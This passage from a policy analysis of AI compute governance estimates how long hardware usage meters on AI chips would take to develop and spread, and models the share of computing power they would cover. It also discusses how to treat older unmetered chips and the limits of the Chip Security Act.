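The ratings mainly cover engineering. A registry is technically simple, but somebody still has to pass the law, persuade other countries to share data and penalise owners who don't report. Ansari is mainly concerned that the mechanisms most useful for checking compliance with a treaty, such as meters on chips, are also among the least developed.

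Ansari relies on an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop those meters, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, the first chips with meters would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

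Governments may have less leverage by the time the meters could be ready. Ansari expects chipmaking to become less concentrated in a few companies over roughly the same period.

### Chips already in service

Nobody can add a tamper-resistant meter to a chip that is already in a server, which is why deployment takes so long. The share of computing power that has meters depends on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones. If total capacity grows *g*-fold a year and every new chip has a meter, the share after *t* years is

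1 − *g*^(−*t*),

ignoring old chips that owners scrap. The table uses the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, and a much slower one for comparison.

| Years after meters become standard | Share with meters, 2.6-fold growth | Share with meters, 1.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 23% |
| 2 | 85% | 41% |
| 4 | 98% | 65% |

At the recent growth rate, metered chips would provide about 98% of computing power four years after they first go on sale. The remaining 2% would still be a huge amount, because the stock of unmetered chips keeps growing until metered ones are available. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents. At the same growth rate, the unmetered stock would reach about 63 million if metered chips took 18 months to arrive and almost 700 million if they took four years, though growth may well slow before then. A single site with 100,000 old H100s could reach the EU's threshold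 in about three days at 40% utilisation.

A regulator could assume that old chips had run at full speed the whole time. Owners who wanted a lower figure could replace the chips or let auditors check their workloads. This would be harsh on a university with ageing GPUs that are often idle, but it would give companies a reason to adopt meters sooner.

Age matters much less for the other parts of the passport. An owner can register a ten-year-old GPU as easily as a new one, so a register of capacity wouldn't have to wait for meters.

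The Chip Security Act would do less for older chips, because its requirement would apply only when somebody exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. If the department took the full year to write its rules, GPUs that left the US before December 2027 would need no mechanism unless their owners later resold or moved them openly.
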